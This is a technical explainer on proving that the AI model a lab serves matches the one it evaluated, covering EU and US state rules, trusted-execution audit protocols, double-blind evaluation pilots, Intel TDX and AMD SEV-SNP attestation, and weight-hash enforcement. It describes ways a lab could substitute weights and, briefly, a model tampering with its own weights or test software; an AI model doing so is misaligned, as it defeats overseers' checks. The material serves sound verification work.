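The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI and the state laws in California and New York require assessments and disclosures, but leave it to the developer to make sure these describe the model it deploys. None of them requires the developer to prove cryptographically that its servers run the weights it assessed.

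The EU Code is voluntary, but regulators will presume that companies following it comply with the EU AI Act, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, by the law firm BCLP, explains that signatories must send the EU's AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report before placing a model on the market. This applies only to models with systemic risk, roughly the most advanced ones. The Code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) calls evaluations "integral along the entire model lifecycle". Signatories also agree to update the report after launch if further training or new tools materially change what the model can do, though the developer is the first to judge whether a change is material.

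The Code comes closest to asking for cryptographic evidence in its documentation rules. The *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* requires signatories to keep their model documentation up to date. The accompanying form has a field for evidence of the model's authenticity, where available, and suggests a secure hash if the developer distributes the model's files or a web address if it offers the model as a service. The lab in the running example could enter a web address, which would not show which weights the service runs. The Commission gained the power to enforce the Act's rules for these models on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

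California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Large developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, including the results and the role of any outside evaluators. They must also explain how they decide whether a modification is substantial enough to require a new report. The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a signed record could be evidence against a lab that assessed one model and knowingly described another.

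New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to keep enough detail about their tests for third parties to replicate them. Later amendments replaced much of that text with requirements modelled on California's.

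## Running the evaluation inside a trusted execution environment

An evaluator who tests through the lab's interface has to trust the lab about which weights are running, and the lab can read every question. Getting the weight files would solve both problems, but labs guard them closely. Trask, Messing and colleagues write in *Double Blind Evals* (2026) that they know of no outside evaluator that has received a frontier model's unencrypted weights in order to protect a benchmark.

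A TEE offers a way around this. For the lab's 70-billion-parameter model, the test could run as follows:

1. A test program starts in a confidential VM, and the processor measures it.
2. The lab and the evaluator each check an attestation report with that measurement. The lab then sends its weights and the evaluator its questions, over encrypted channels that end inside the VM.
3. The program computes the model hash, 4be1...c07a.
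4. It puts the 400 prompts to the model, grades the answers and counts 12 harmful ones.
5. It hashes the model hash, the test configuration and the result together, and writes this combined hash into the report data.
6. The processor signs an attestation report containing the program's measurement and the report data.

A reader recomputes the combined hash from the published values and compares it with the report data. If the lab had changed "12 of 400" to "2 of 400", the hashes would not match. The reader also checks the processor's signature and confirms that the measurement belongs to a test program that people outside the lab have inspected. The evaluator should still sign the record, because the processor's signature is not evidence that the test questions were well chosen.

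### What the signature covers

Imamura gives a general notation for this construction. S is the secret thing under audit, and H is the hash function:

```
d_Aud = (h_S, h_ConfBld, h_Aux, Conf_Aud, Verdict)
R_Aud = AR_Aud(H(d_Aud))
```

Here h_S is the hash of S, and h_Aux is the hash of any secret extra input. If S is source code, h_ConfBld is the hash of its build settings. Conf_Aud is the audit's public configuration, and Verdict is the audit's result, which can be a score. AR_Aud(x) is an attestation report from the audit program with x in its report data. The developer publishes d_Aud and R_Aud and keeps S secret.

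Imamura wants the design to have two properties, binding and non-disclosure. Binding means that if the verifier accepts, the running system produced the stated verdict under the stated configuration. Imamura goes through the ways a dishonest developer might cheat. A developer can't forge R_Aud without breaking the hardware's protection of its signing key. A doctored audit program that always reports a pass would have a different measurement, and the verifier can work out the correct one from the public release. A genuine certificate for another model contains the wrong h_S, so it won't match the running system.

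Non-disclosure means that the verifier learns nothing about S beyond its hash, the audit configuration and the verdict. The other published entries are all hashes, so this holds as long as nobody can guess the secret inputs. Depending on the test, the verdict may reveal very little about the model, as a single percentage does, or much more, as a full log of its answers would.

For ordinary software, Imamura adds a second program that builds the source code inside a TEE and signs the source's hash together with the measurement of the finished program. This signature is needed to link an audit of the source to the program that runs. Weights need no build step, because the server loads the same files that the auditor tested. The verifier only needs to compare h_S with the hash that the server's open software reports.

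Auditing the weights as given shortens the chain of evidence but limits what an audit can establish. A tool can sometimes prove that source code is free of a particular kind of fault, but a program that audits weights mostly has to run the model and count failures, so the verdict covers only the prompts it tried. The certificate also doesn't show how the lab trained the model.

This kind of certificate can serve many deployments because it records a finished computation. Imamura therefore leaves out the nonce, a random value that would prove the report was fresh. However, if the chip maker revokes the firmware version that the machine was running, the certificate no longer verifies and the developer has to repeat the audit, which for a language model means paying for the computing time again. The second score may also differ slightly from the first, since language models usually generate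 text with some randomness.

In principle, a zero-knowledge proof could replace the hardware. This is a mathematical proof that a computation gave a certain result, without revealing its secret inputs. Imamura rejects this for heavy audits because the overhead of such proofs grows with the complexity of the computation, while a TEE only slows the program by a roughly constant factor. Imamura's prototype scans Python scripts for security flaws on Intel SGX, an early single-process TEE, which is a much smaller task than evaluating a model.

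### Attestable Audits: prepare, audit, inference

Schnabl and colleagues designed their protocol for a separate evaluator who wants to keep the questions secret. Imamura's design has no such evaluator, though its secret extra input could hold the questions. Each step of Schnabl's three-step protocol begins with a TEE booting from a public image, generating a fresh key pair and putting the public key in an attestation report. Anyone who has checked the report can use that key to encrypt material that only the program inside the TEE can read.

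The optional prepare step proves that a quantised copy was made from the full model, in the way already described for converted copies. The TEE quantises the lab's full model, M, into a copy, M_q, and attests to the hashes of both models together. It then publishes the attestation in a transparency log and returns the encrypted M_q to the lab.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest that a lab could serve the full M and use this proof to convince people that an audit of M_q is a valid approximation. Their tests show why the proof isn't enough for that. A 4-bit model inside a TEE scored 51.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, while the 16-bit version on a GPU scored 58.9%, though part of that gap comes from a different context size. They found hardly any difference in toxicity. The 2-bit, 4-bit and 8-bit copies gave toxic answers to 10, 12 and 11 of 500 prompts, but these counts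 are too small to rule out a real difference of a percentage point or so.

In the audit step, the lab uploads the encrypted model and the auditor uploads the encrypted test code and questions. The TEE runs them in a sandbox so malicious code in either upload can't interfere with the hashing or signing. The test code outputs a single aggregated result, R. The TEE publishes R with an attestation, then shuts down. The auditor shows the code and questions only to a regulator, so users see only a hash of them and rely on the regulator's judgement that the test is sensible.

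Anyone building this step should follow the paper's prose rather than its pseudocode. In the prose, the attestation ties the hashes of the model and the test to the score, R. The pseudocode passes only the two hashes to the attestation call and publishes R separately, so the processor's signature would not cover the score, and someone could publish a better score alongside a genuine attestation.

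The inference step links the audited model to the one being served. A new TEE fetches the earlier attestations from the log and includes them in its own. It then loads the lab's model, hashes it and shuts down if the hash differs from the audited one. Each answer comes with an attestation linking the model hash, the prompt, the answer and R. A user who gets a harmful answer from a model with a good score can give this attestation to the regulator as evidence that the audit missed something.

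Schnabl and colleagues built their prototype on AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's system for isolating a virtual machine, which limited them to CPUs. They ran Llama-3.1-8B, stored at 4 bits per weight, on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks covering general knowledge, summarising and toxicity. In the table below, a token is a piece of text, about four characters long in these tests.

| Setup | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens |
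|---|---|---|
| Nitro Enclave, 4 cores | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| Same number of cores, no enclave | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| L40S GPU, no enclave, 16-bit model | 202 | $0.12 |

The prototype costs about 48 times as much as GPU inference, based on the paper's figures for the enclave. The paper reports 21.7 times, but that is the ratio for an ordinary processor without an enclave. Most of the slowdown comes from running without a GPU, since the enclave cut speed by only about 10%. The enclave roughly doubled the cost because it needed a larger rented machine.

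At this speed, a thorough safety test is hardly practical. If the example suite tries each of its 400 prompts with all ten jailbreak templates, five times each, the model has to write 20,000 answers. At 200 tokens an answer, the small Llama model would take 25 days in the enclave, compared with five and a half hours on the GPU.

Schnabl and colleagues wrote in 2025 that GPUs with their own TEE features might reduce the overhead to about five times, but that these features did not support several GPUs working together. Both statements are now out of date. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes a trial on eight H200 GPUs in which confidential mode added 6.7% to the time for ordinary inference. The running example needs several GPUs because the lab's weights take up 140 GB, and an H100 has 80 or 94 GB of memory, depending on the version.

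The prototype also required users to trust Amazon as both the cloud operator and the maker of the secure hardware. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several kinds of TEE, so that readers can choose which to trust. This makes a result harder to fake but leaks more likely, since a single broken TEE could expose the weights or the questions.

### PAL\*M: adding a GPU and proving the protocol

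Chantasantitam and colleagues built their PAL\*M framework on an Intel TDX confidential VM with an NVIDIA H100. For an evaluation, PAL\*M hashes the model, the tokenizer, the test questions and the score, and the processor signs the hashes and the name of the operation. The evidence also includes a signed statement from the GPU about its firmware and settings. Without that statement, the machine's owner could attach an ordinary GPU and tamper with the calculations on it.

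PAL\*M can sign other operations in the same way, including fine-tuning and quantisation, so readers can chain the results. For example, one attestation might show that a served 8-bit copy came from the lab's 16-bit weights, and another might give the copy's own test score.

The machine's owner could change a record on disk after the software has hashed the file but before the model uses it, so PAL\*M hashes each record as the program reads it. Training programs usually read records in random order, which would make an ordinary running hash give a different result each time. PAL\*M instead maps each record to a large number and multiplies the numbers together modulo a 2,048-bit prime, which gives the same product in any order. It includes each record's position in that record's hash, so the owner can't swap two records without changing the product.

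This method costs about 2.3 to 2.6 milliseconds per record. The share of running time that it adds depends on how much work the model does for each record:

| Operation | Data in memory | Data on disk |
|---|---|---|
| Training GPT-2 | 0.01% | 5.6% |
| Fine-tuning three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters | 0.1–0.2% | 1.4–2.3% |
| Quantising Llama-3.1-8B | 4.8% | – |
| Evaluation on MMLU | 0.9–2.5% | 7.7–11.2% |
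| Evaluation on translation | 0.1–0.4% | 0.2–0.5% |
| Chat session of 50 prompts | 3.8–11.4% | – |
| Single prompt | 46–66% | – |
| Preparing a text dataset | 0.4% | 38% |

Chantasantitam and colleagues summarise the overhead as under 11% for common operations, though two of their figures slightly exceed that. The percentages are shares of the total running time. They include measuring and signing but not the overhead of the TEE itself, because the comparison machine was also running TDX. The lower figures are the relevant ones for evaluations, because an evaluator can easily load a test like MMLU, whose questions took up less than 30 MB, into memory. Testing Llama-3.1-8B on the MMLU questions took 7.93 minutes with PAL\*M and 7.73 without.

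Chantasantitam and colleagues also formally verified PAL\*M's protocol with the Tamarin Prover, a program that checks whether an attacker could break a security protocol. In their model, the attacker controls the host machine and the network. The proof shows that this attacker can't forge an attestation, replay an old one as new or alter the inputs without the verifier detecting it.

The proof covers the protocol's design, not the Python code that implements it. It treats the GPU and the confidential VM as one unit, so it doesn't cover an attacker who reassigns the GPU. It also leaves out physical attacks and side channels, which leak information through signals such as timing.

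PAL\*M is weaker than Attestable Audits at keeping the evaluator's questions secret. The host saves incoming data to its own disk before the confidential VM reads it. A lab that runs the host could read the test set there, unless the evaluator found a way to send it encrypted.

### The double-blind pilots

The nonprofit OpenMined develops PySyft, an open-source library that lets organisations run code on each other's private data. In 2024, Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute used it to rehearse an evaluation in which neither side could see the other's material. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* explains that they used only public material. The model was GPT-2, and the test was five rows from a biology dataset. It ran on an H100 with AMD SEV-SNP on Microsoft's cloud, and transferring the files and running the test took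 71 seconds, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

The first pilots with real secrets followed in August 2026. Google DeepMind provided Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small commercial model. AVERI, a nonprofit that audits AI companies, tested it on unused prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry group MLCommons. The Singapore AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own prompts, written to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore. Both tests ran on Google's cloud, in an Intel TDX confidential VM with one H100.

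The procedure gives the two sides nearly equal power. The side that rents the machine can switch it off but has no other special control. Each side asks for a signed hash of the software, uploads its own material and reviews the other's code. The TEE runs nothing until both have approved.

The code review is difficult because the lab's inference code and the evaluator's grading code may both contain trade secrets. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side black out parts of its code. A tool then confirms that the hidden parts call only functions on an agreed list, none of which can send data out of the machine, so an evaluator can approve code without being able to read all of it.

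The Gemini pilot didn't fully achieve this. Rewriting the model's code to use only open-source functions would have taken too much engineering, so some of the code remained closed to inspection. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Outsiders also can't rebuild the operating system image and get the same hash, because each build takes a private signing key as an input.

A more serious weakness is that, in the pilot, Google was both the cloud provider and the lab whose model was under test. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation report. Trask and colleagues explain that a TEE protects its users unless the cloud provider and the chip maker collude. Imamura recommends a neutral host because an interested party with physical access to a machine may be able to extract its signing keys. AVERI could ask to use another company's cloud next time, though Google would then have to trust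 that company's data centre with its weights.

**The pilots did not tie the tested weights to the ones that Google serves to the public.** Google streamed the weights into the TEE when the test began. Trask and colleagues do not describe a published hash of those weights, or any comparison with the weights behind the public Gemini service. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) presents the project as a way to stop test questions from leaking into training, and does not claim that the tested and public weights were linked. The evaluators had to take Google's word that the weights were those of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

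The pilot also produced no public evaluation record. AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the answers themselves, so any score depended on their word rather than on the hardware's signature. MINT Research, summarising AVERI's account, says that AVERI gave Google a confidential report and that nobody published a score. AVERI took no payment for the work.

Grading outside the TEE is reasonable when people have to judge the answers, but it limits what the processor can sign. In Attestable Audits, code inside the TEE computes the score, so the attestation can cover it. With human graders, the TEE could still sign hashes of the model, the questions and the answers, and the evaluator could sign the score separately. An auditor with access to the answers could later check the grading.

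Adding a model hash to the next pilot should be fairly easy, because PAL\*M already computes one on the same kind of hardware. Google would then have to publish the hash and show that its public servers load weights with the same hash, which is a much larger job.

Trask and colleagues also speculate that a TEE could help with testing advanced models on cyberattacks. If such a model tried to alter its own weights or the test software, they write, the hash would stop matching and the machine would halt. The hardware measures software as it loads, so this would require an additional mechanism to keep hashing the weights and the software throughout the test.

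According to Trask and colleagues, legal agreements and code review were the slowest part of the pilots, and computing overhead was a minor issue. Better software can reduce at least some of the repeated work. *Cove*, a 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning paper, criticizes existing schemes for each using a custom protocol, which means working out the chain of trust again whenever the parties, files or trust assumptions change.

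The Cove framework breaks audits into attested stages that people can reuse and combine. Its three worked examples are a confidential benchmark, a service that attests to its model's capabilities as it answers, and a check in which two parties verify each other's capabilities. The open-source version runs on Intel TDX and has completed the benchmark example. An evaluator could inspect the shared stages once, but would still have to negotiate legal terms with each lab.

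### Tests that look inside the model

All these tests judge a model by its answers. Some evaluators also want to examine its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer, or alter them to see how its behaviour changes. McCann-Sayles and Verma argue that many failures can be found only with this access. Labs are even more reluctant to grant it than to allow ordinary testing, which makes a TEE attractive.

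Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, tried running an evaluation inside a trusted execution environment with GLM-5.1, a model of about 744 billion parameters. It used eight H200 GPUs and vllm-lens, a tool from the UK's AI Security Institute for recording and altering activations. McCann-Sayles and Verma report that confidential mode added 33 to 38% overhead, with 33.4% for GLM-5.1. Their account appears on the website of Tinfoil, which supplied the platform.

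Most of this overhead comes from turning off CUDA Graphs, a technique in which the inference engine records the sequence of GPU instructions for producing a token once and then replays it with a single instruction. The tool turns it off because it copies out activations with small pieces of Python code between the model's layers, and a replay skips that code. The main processor then has to send the GPU hundreds of separate instructions for each token. Each one takes longer in confidential mode because the traffic between the processor and the GPU is encrypted.

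McCann-Sayles and Verma tested this explanation by turning off the recordings without loading the tool. The times are in seconds:

| Configuration | Confidential mode off | Confidential mode on | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal inference | 0.445 | 0.494 | 11.1% |
| Recordings off, no tool | 1.589 | 2.114 | 33.1% |
| Recordings off, with tool | 1.567 | 2.168 | 38.3% |

Turning off the recordings accounts for nearly all of the increase. It also made inference about 3.6 times slower even without confidential mode, so an evaluator using this tool loses far more speed from turning off the recordings than from the TEE. McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest turning the recordings off only for the layers under study, which would reduce both slowdowns.

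Secrecy is harder to preserve in such a test because activations reveal far more about a model than a failure rate does. An evaluator who could export them freely might learn a lot about the weights, so Pour Demain's design includes controls that restrict and monitor what leaves the TEE. The lab and the evaluator have to agree on those limits before the test, because the attestation can show which export rules were in force but not whether they were strict enough.

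## How Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP measure a server's software

An evaluation record shows what the evaluator tested. The user also needs evidence about the rented server, starting with what the processor records while the cloud operator creates the confidential VM. Intel and AMD processors measure the first software placed in the VM's memory in much the same way, but they differ in how they record what happens after the VM starts.

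### The launch measurement on TDX

The cloud operator's host software builds the VM by adding pages of memory, usually 4,096 bytes each. The TDX module, an Intel program that runs beneath the host software and outside its control, adds each page's address to a running SHA-384 hash. If the host software requests it, the module also hashes the page's contents in 256-byte pieces (Intel, 2025). When the host finishes the build, the module finalizes the hash as a 48-byte value called MRTD, which then stays fixed.

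The host can skip measuring a page's contents, for example because the VM will wipe that page anyway. Skipping this step changes MRTD, so the host can't load an unmeasured program and still produce the expected value.

On Google's cloud, MRTD covers only the virtual firmware, the small program that starts the VM and looks for an operating system. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM measurement register contents* lists where the rest of the start-up software goes:

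| Register | What it records on Google Cloud |
|---|---|
| MRTD | The virtual firmware |
| RTMR[0] | The firmware's configuration, including its rules on which signed software may start |
| RTMR[1] | The bootloader, which loads the operating system |
| RTMR[2] | The Linux kernel and its command line, the options it starts with |
| RTMR[3] | Whatever the customer's own software adds |

### Four registers that only grow

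The four RTMRs are TDX's runtime registers. Each starts at zero, and software inside the VM can change one only by extending it with a new value, x:

```
new RTMR[i] = SHA-384(old RTMR[i] || x)
```

The two bars mean joining one string of bytes to the other. The result depends on every value added so far and on their order. During start-up, each program hashes the next one and extends a register with the hash before handing over control. Once a malicious kernel is running, it can add entries, but it can't remove the entry the bootloader made about it.

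A verifier cannot recover the individual entries from a 48-byte register, so the VM also supplies an event log that lists them. The verifier starts from zero, repeats each extension in the log and compares the result with the register value in the signed quote. If someone has edited the log, the two values differ.

Software inside the VM supplies every x, so the registers are only as trustworthy as the firmware that makes the first entries. Malicious firmware could record the hash of an approved kernel and start a different one. The verifier therefore has to check that MRTD matches firmware it trusts before relying on the other registers. This can be difficult on a rented server because the cloud operator often supplies the firmware. Google, for example, starts each new VM with its latest firmware, so an update can change MRTD even when the lab has changed nothing.

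TDX also has a 48-byte field called MRCONFIGID, which the host fills in when it creates the VM. Nobody can change it afterwards, but the hardware doesn't check that the value is true. Imamura explains how Confidential Containers, a system for running packaged programs inside confidential VMs, uses such a field. The host writes the hash of a policy into it and passes the policy to a program in the VM. That program hashes the policy, compares the result with the field, and starts only the containers the policy allows. The launch measurement identifies the program that makes this comparison. Without such a program, the operator could write any hash into MRCONFIGID and the processor would still sign it.

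### From a TDREPORT to a signed quote

TDX produces its evidence in two stages. The processor first makes a TDREPORT, which only the same machine can check, and another program then turns it into a quote that anyone can check:

1. Software in the VM asks the TDX module for a report and supplies 64 bytes of report data.
2. The module collects MRTD, the runtime registers, the configuration fields and the report data. The report also identifies the TDX module and gives the security version of the processor's own firmware.
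3. The processor adds a message authentication code, a checksum that requires a secret key. The key never leaves the processor.
4. The VM passes the TDREPORT out through the host. The host can withhold it, but any alteration would make the checksum fail.
5. The Quoting Enclave, a small program protected by Intel SGX on the same machine, asks the processor to check the code. If the check succeeds, the enclave signs the contents, producing the quote.

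The Quoting Enclave usually generates its own signing key the first time it runs. A second SGX program, the Provisioning Certification Enclave, signs a certificate for that key using its own key, which Intel has certified. The verifier follows the chain from the quote to the Quoting Enclave's key, then to the Provisioning Certification Enclave's key, and then to Intel.

Some newer Intel platforms can replace the two SGX programs with a dedicated confidential VM that creates the quotes and a hardware security engine that certifies the VM's key. The quote fields that matter for the model hash stay the same.

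If the processor receives a firmware update between steps 3 and 5, its secret key may change, which would make the check fail. A single failure is therefore not a sign of an attack, and the server needs to handle it. Intel recommends requesting a fresh report and retrying several times.

### The launch measurement on SEV-SNP

On AMD servers, the AMD Secure Processor, a small separate processor on the same chip, takes the measurement. For each memory page the host adds, it computes a new measurement by hashing together the previous measurement, a hash of the page's contents, and the page's address, type and permissions. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026) point out in *AMD SEV-SNP* that loading the same pages in a different order gives a different measurement.

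The Secure Processor leaves the contents of the page that holds the VM's communication keys out of the measurement, because the keys are new at every launch and would change the measurement each time. It includes the starting state of each virtual processor, so the same software has different measurements on servers with 16 and 32 virtual processors. The lab therefore has to publish a reference value for each size it rents.

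How much software the measurement covers depends on how the cloud starts the VM. In a direct boot, the host supplies the kernel along with the firmware. According to Asad and colleagues, the measurement in this case includes the firmware, the kernel, its command line and the initial ramdisk (a small set of files that the kernel unpacks into memory). On Google Cloud, the measurement covers the firmware and the virtual processors' starting states, but not the kernel. The field has the same name in both cases, so a verifier needs to know how the host started the VM.

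An optional identity block can stop the wrong software from starting. The lab signs the expected measurement, and the Secure Processor aborts the launch if the actual measurement differs. Later reports include a hash of the lab's signing key, so a verifier could accept any version the lab has signed instead of keeping a list of measurements. This suits the lab, but it isn't enough for a user who doubts the lab, because the lab could sign software built to deceive them.

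### AMD's report and its signing key

SEV-SNP reports have two fields that can carry other data. The first is HOST_DATA, AMD's counterpart to MRCONFIGID. The host sets it to a 32-byte value at launch, and that value appears in every report. The second is the report data, 64 bytes that the VM supplies with each report request, as on TDX.

The VM sends its request to the Secure Processor over an encrypted channel, so the host can't change the report data on the way. Since a 2024 revision of AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025), the host can also request a report about a VM. The firmware fills that report's data field with zeros and marks the host as the source, so an operator can't use this route to obtain a signature on a model hash of its choosing.

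SEV-SNP also divides the VM into four privilege levels, numbered 0 to 3, with 0 the most powerful. Software at level 0 can keep memory that an operating system running at level 2 can't read or alter. Each report includes a privilege level. Software can request reports only for its own level or a less powerful one, so only software at level 0 can request a report marked 0.

The Secure Processor itself signs the report, so AMD needs no separate quoting program. It normally signs with the Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK), which it derives from its firmware's version numbers and secrets unique to the chip. Because the key changes with the firmware version, a verifier can reject signatures from versions with known flaws, although Asad and colleagues report that researchers have extracted the underlying secret from an older generation of chips.

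In the certificate chain, AMD's root key signs a certificate for each processor family's intermediate key. The intermediate key signs the VCEK's certificate, and the VCEK signs the report. A VCEK identifies one physical chip. Some cloud operators prefer to hide which chip signed, so they use a different key, the VLEK, which AMD issues to the operator and certifies in a similar way.

### A virtual TPM in place of runtime registers

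SEV-SNP has no counterpart to the RTMRs, so software has no hardware register in which to log what it loads after launch. A report that the VM requests after a month contains the same launch measurement as one from its first minute.

A virtual TPM can fill the gap. It is a program that does the job of a trusted platform module (TPM), a security chip in many ordinary computers. A TPM keeps append-only registers, which software extends in the same way as the RTMRs, and signs their values.

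Google's cloud offers a virtual TPM that records the bootloader and kernel, but Google manages it, according to Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation*. Google's software signs the TPM's registers, not the AMD chip, so anyone relying on them has to trust the cloud operator, which the check is meant to avoid. With SEV-SNP on Google's cloud, the hardware-signed evidence about start-up stops at the firmware, while with TDX it also covers the kernel.

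The alternative is to run the virtual TPM inside the confidential VM, at privilege level 0. A small program called the Secure VM Service Module (SVSM) hosts it there, while the operating system runs at level 2. The launch measurement covers the SVSM. A compromised operating system can still add entries to the registers, but it can't rewrite them or extract the virtual TPM's signing key.

The verifier now has to connect the virtual TPM's signature to AMD's. The SVSM can request a level 0 report and put a hash of the virtual TPM's public key in the report data. The verifier checks AMD's signature, the launch measurement and the level, then uses the key to check the signature on the registers. It still needs the event log to identify the entries recorded in those registers.

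This arrangement adds software that has to be correct, and many servers don't use it. In simpler SEV-SNP deployments, the operating system itself runs at level 0, so a virtual TPM at the same level would have no protection from an attacker who took over the kernel.

Some TPM registers also contain less information than a verifier needs. Register 7 records the rules for which signed software may start. Two different system images signed with the same key can produce the same register 7 value, so it can't confirm which server program is running.

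### Where a model hash could go

| Purpose | Intel TDX | AMD SEV-SNP | Who writes it | When | Can it change after boot? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch measurement | MRTD, 48 bytes | MEASUREMENT, 48 bytes | The TDX module or AMD Secure Processor, from what the host loads | Before the VM starts | No |
| Value set by the host | MRCONFIGID, 48 bytes | HOST_DATA, 32 bytes | The cloud operator's host software | When creating the VM | No |
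| Runtime registers | Four RTMRs, 48 bytes each | None in hardware; a virtual TPM can supply them | Software inside the VM | At any time | Yes, but only by extension |
| Report data | REPORTDATA, 64 bytes | REPORT_DATA, 64 bytes | Software inside the VM | With each report | Yes, each report can carry a new value |

The lab's 32-byte model hash fits in any of these. It can enter the launch measurement only indirectly, as part of the software that the processor hashes.

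A runtime register offers some protection that report data doesn't. Suppose the server loads the correct weights and records h, and an attacker takes control of it a week later. The attacker can request a new report with any report data, but can't remove the earlier entry from the register. If the attacker then loads a second model, neither field would necessarily reveal it, because the attacker's software could choose not to record it.

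### Why the launch measurement misses the weights

The launch measurement is final before the VM runs its first instruction, so it can't include weights that the server later reads from disk. *Attestable Builds* (Hugenroth, Lins and colleagues, 2025) describes the same limit on SEV-SNP, where the hardware's attestation guarantees stop at boot.

Suppose the lab rents two identical servers, one with the evaluated weights on its disk and the other with an 8-bit copy. Both start the same firmware, kernel and server program with the same options. As a result, MRTD and the first three runtime registers match on TDX, and the launch measurements match on SEV-SNP. Every signature is genuine, but a verifier can't use these fields to distinguish the evaluated model from the 8-bit copy.

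Loading the weights as part of the launch would close the gap in theory, but AMD's method would have to hash about 34 million pages one after another. Each new model would also change the launch measurement, even if the software stayed the same. More seriously, AMD specifies that the host supplies the launch pages unencrypted, so the cloud operator could copy the weights that the lab wants to protect.

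The same gap affects the inference engine if it sits on a disk. The lab can put the engine in the initial ramdisk, or build a dm-verity tree over a read-only software disk and put the root hash on the kernel's command line. Software in the ramdisk then checks every block against that root. A third option is Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture, which hashes files as programs use them and extends a runtime register with each result. The verifier can compare the resulting log of file paths and hashes with an approved list. Binding the weights to the attestation report requires similar extra software inside the VM.

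### Why outsiders need to see the server software

The program inside the VM computes the model hash, so it can report a hash that doesn't match the model it runs. The lab could write a server program that hashes the evaluated files, discards them and loads a cheaper model. The processor would measure this program accurately and sign a genuine report, and a user who couldn't inspect the program couldn't detect the substitution.

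Publishing the source code lets people look for such tricks, but they also need to know that the running program came from that source. In 2020, attackers broke into a build server at SolarWinds, a company that makes network-management software, and added code to its updates. Hugenroth and colleagues recount that the source code showed no change.

The publisher can connect the source code to the launch measurement by making the build reproducible, so that the same source always produces exactly the same bytes. Anyone can then rebuild the firmware, kernel and other start-up files and compute the measurement. For SEV-SNP, the tool sev-snp-measure computes it from these files, the kernel's command line and the number of virtual processors. The verifier can therefore get a reference value without having to trust the lab to supply it.

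Making a build reproducible takes a lot of work. Timestamps, file order and the location of the build folder can all change the output, and every component the program depends on has to be reproducible too. Debian, a large Linux distribution, took twelve years to produce its first fully reproducible system image. The share of its packages that didn't rebuild identically fell from 6.1% in the 2017 release to 2.0% in the 2023 release. A lab's server image can be much smaller, but a single component that doesn't build identically is enough to change its measurement. The Gemini pilot had this problem with its signing key. A reproducible build protects users only if someone independent of the lab repeats it.

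For software that is hard to handle this way, Hugenroth and colleagues propose running the build inside a TEE, as Imamura later did. Their prototype of these attestable builds runs on AWS Nitro Enclaves. It added 42 seconds of start-up time and made builds about 14% longer in its default configuration. It built the Clang compiler without changes to the source or build scripts. Users have to trust the hardware used for the build, but they don't have to repeat the build.

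The lab could also publish the finished program without its source. Imamura notes that a verifier can compute the expected measurement from a public binary. Machine code is much harder to read than source code, so a hidden trick is more likely to go unnoticed. Outside experts can still reverse-engineer the program, and the lab can't show them one version while running another. None of these options exposes the weights, because the server loads them separately.

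Some labs will refuse to publish their inference engine in any form. An outside auditor could read the private source code, and an attestable build could link that code to the program on the server. Users would then have to trust the auditor to notice if the code hashes one model and runs another.

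## Hashing secret weights as they load and tying the hash to the attestation report

The launch measurement identifies the software that starts on the lab's server. That software then has to hash the 140 GB of weights it reads and get the result into a signed report. There are three ways to bind the hash to the report:

- Enforce: the measured start-up configuration contains the expected hash, and the kernel rejects any disk block that doesn't match it.
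- Log: measured code hashes the weights and extends a runtime register with the result.
- Report: measured code hashes the weights and writes the result into the report data.

Each of these works only if the software hashes the same bytes that the model then uses. That is easy to get wrong when the cloud operator controls the disk.

### Hashing a file and then reading it again

Suppose the server program reads the weight files, hashes them and gets 4be1...c07a, the model hash in the evaluation record. It then starts the inference engine, which opens the files again and loads them into the GPU. The operator's host software handles both sets of disk reads, so it can return the evaluated weights the first time and altered weights the second time. The server would then report the evaluated model's hash while running a different model.

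The mistake is easy to miss in testing. Linux keeps recently read files in memory, so with a small model the second read usually comes from the VM's own protected memory. With 140 GB of weights, the kernel may run out of room, discard some of the data and fetch it from the host's disk again.

Checking a signature on the files has the same weakness, since a malicious host could change the disk after the check. Tinfoil gives this as its reason for not relying on signed model files alone.

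One remedy is to copy the weights into protected memory, hash that copy and load the model from it. Duddu and He do this with models of 7 to 9 billion parameters in a VM with 128 GB of memory, which would not be enough for the lab's model. A program with less memory can read the files in pieces, adding each piece to the hash and sending the same piece to the GPU before discarding it. The hash isn't complete until the whole model has loaded, so the program must not answer prompts before then.

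The other remedy is to check every block against a hash tree each time it arrives from the disk. The engine can then read a file any number of times.

### Enforcing the hash on every read

Tinfoil's open-source tool Modelwrap uses dm-verity, the Linux component that checks a disk against a hash tree, to enforce the model hash. The lab's model would go through these steps:

1. The lab packs the checkpoint folder into a read-only disk image and builds a dm-verity tree over it. The root of the tree is h.
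2. The lab writes h into a configuration file, along with the version of the inference engine and the command that starts it.
3. The lab puts the SHA-256 hash of the configuration file on the kernel's command line, which the attestation report covers.
4. When the VM starts, a measured start-up program hashes the configuration file on the disk and compares the result with the command line.
5. The program passes h to dm-verity and mounts the image.
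6. The engine asks for a block of weights. The kernel fetches the block, hashes it and follows the tree up to the root. If the result matches h, the engine gets the data, and otherwise it gets a read error.

The engine needs no changes, so Tinfoil can run the standard version of vLLM, a widely used open-source engine. Android phones have used dm-verity to protect their system software since 2013, so the technique is also well tested.

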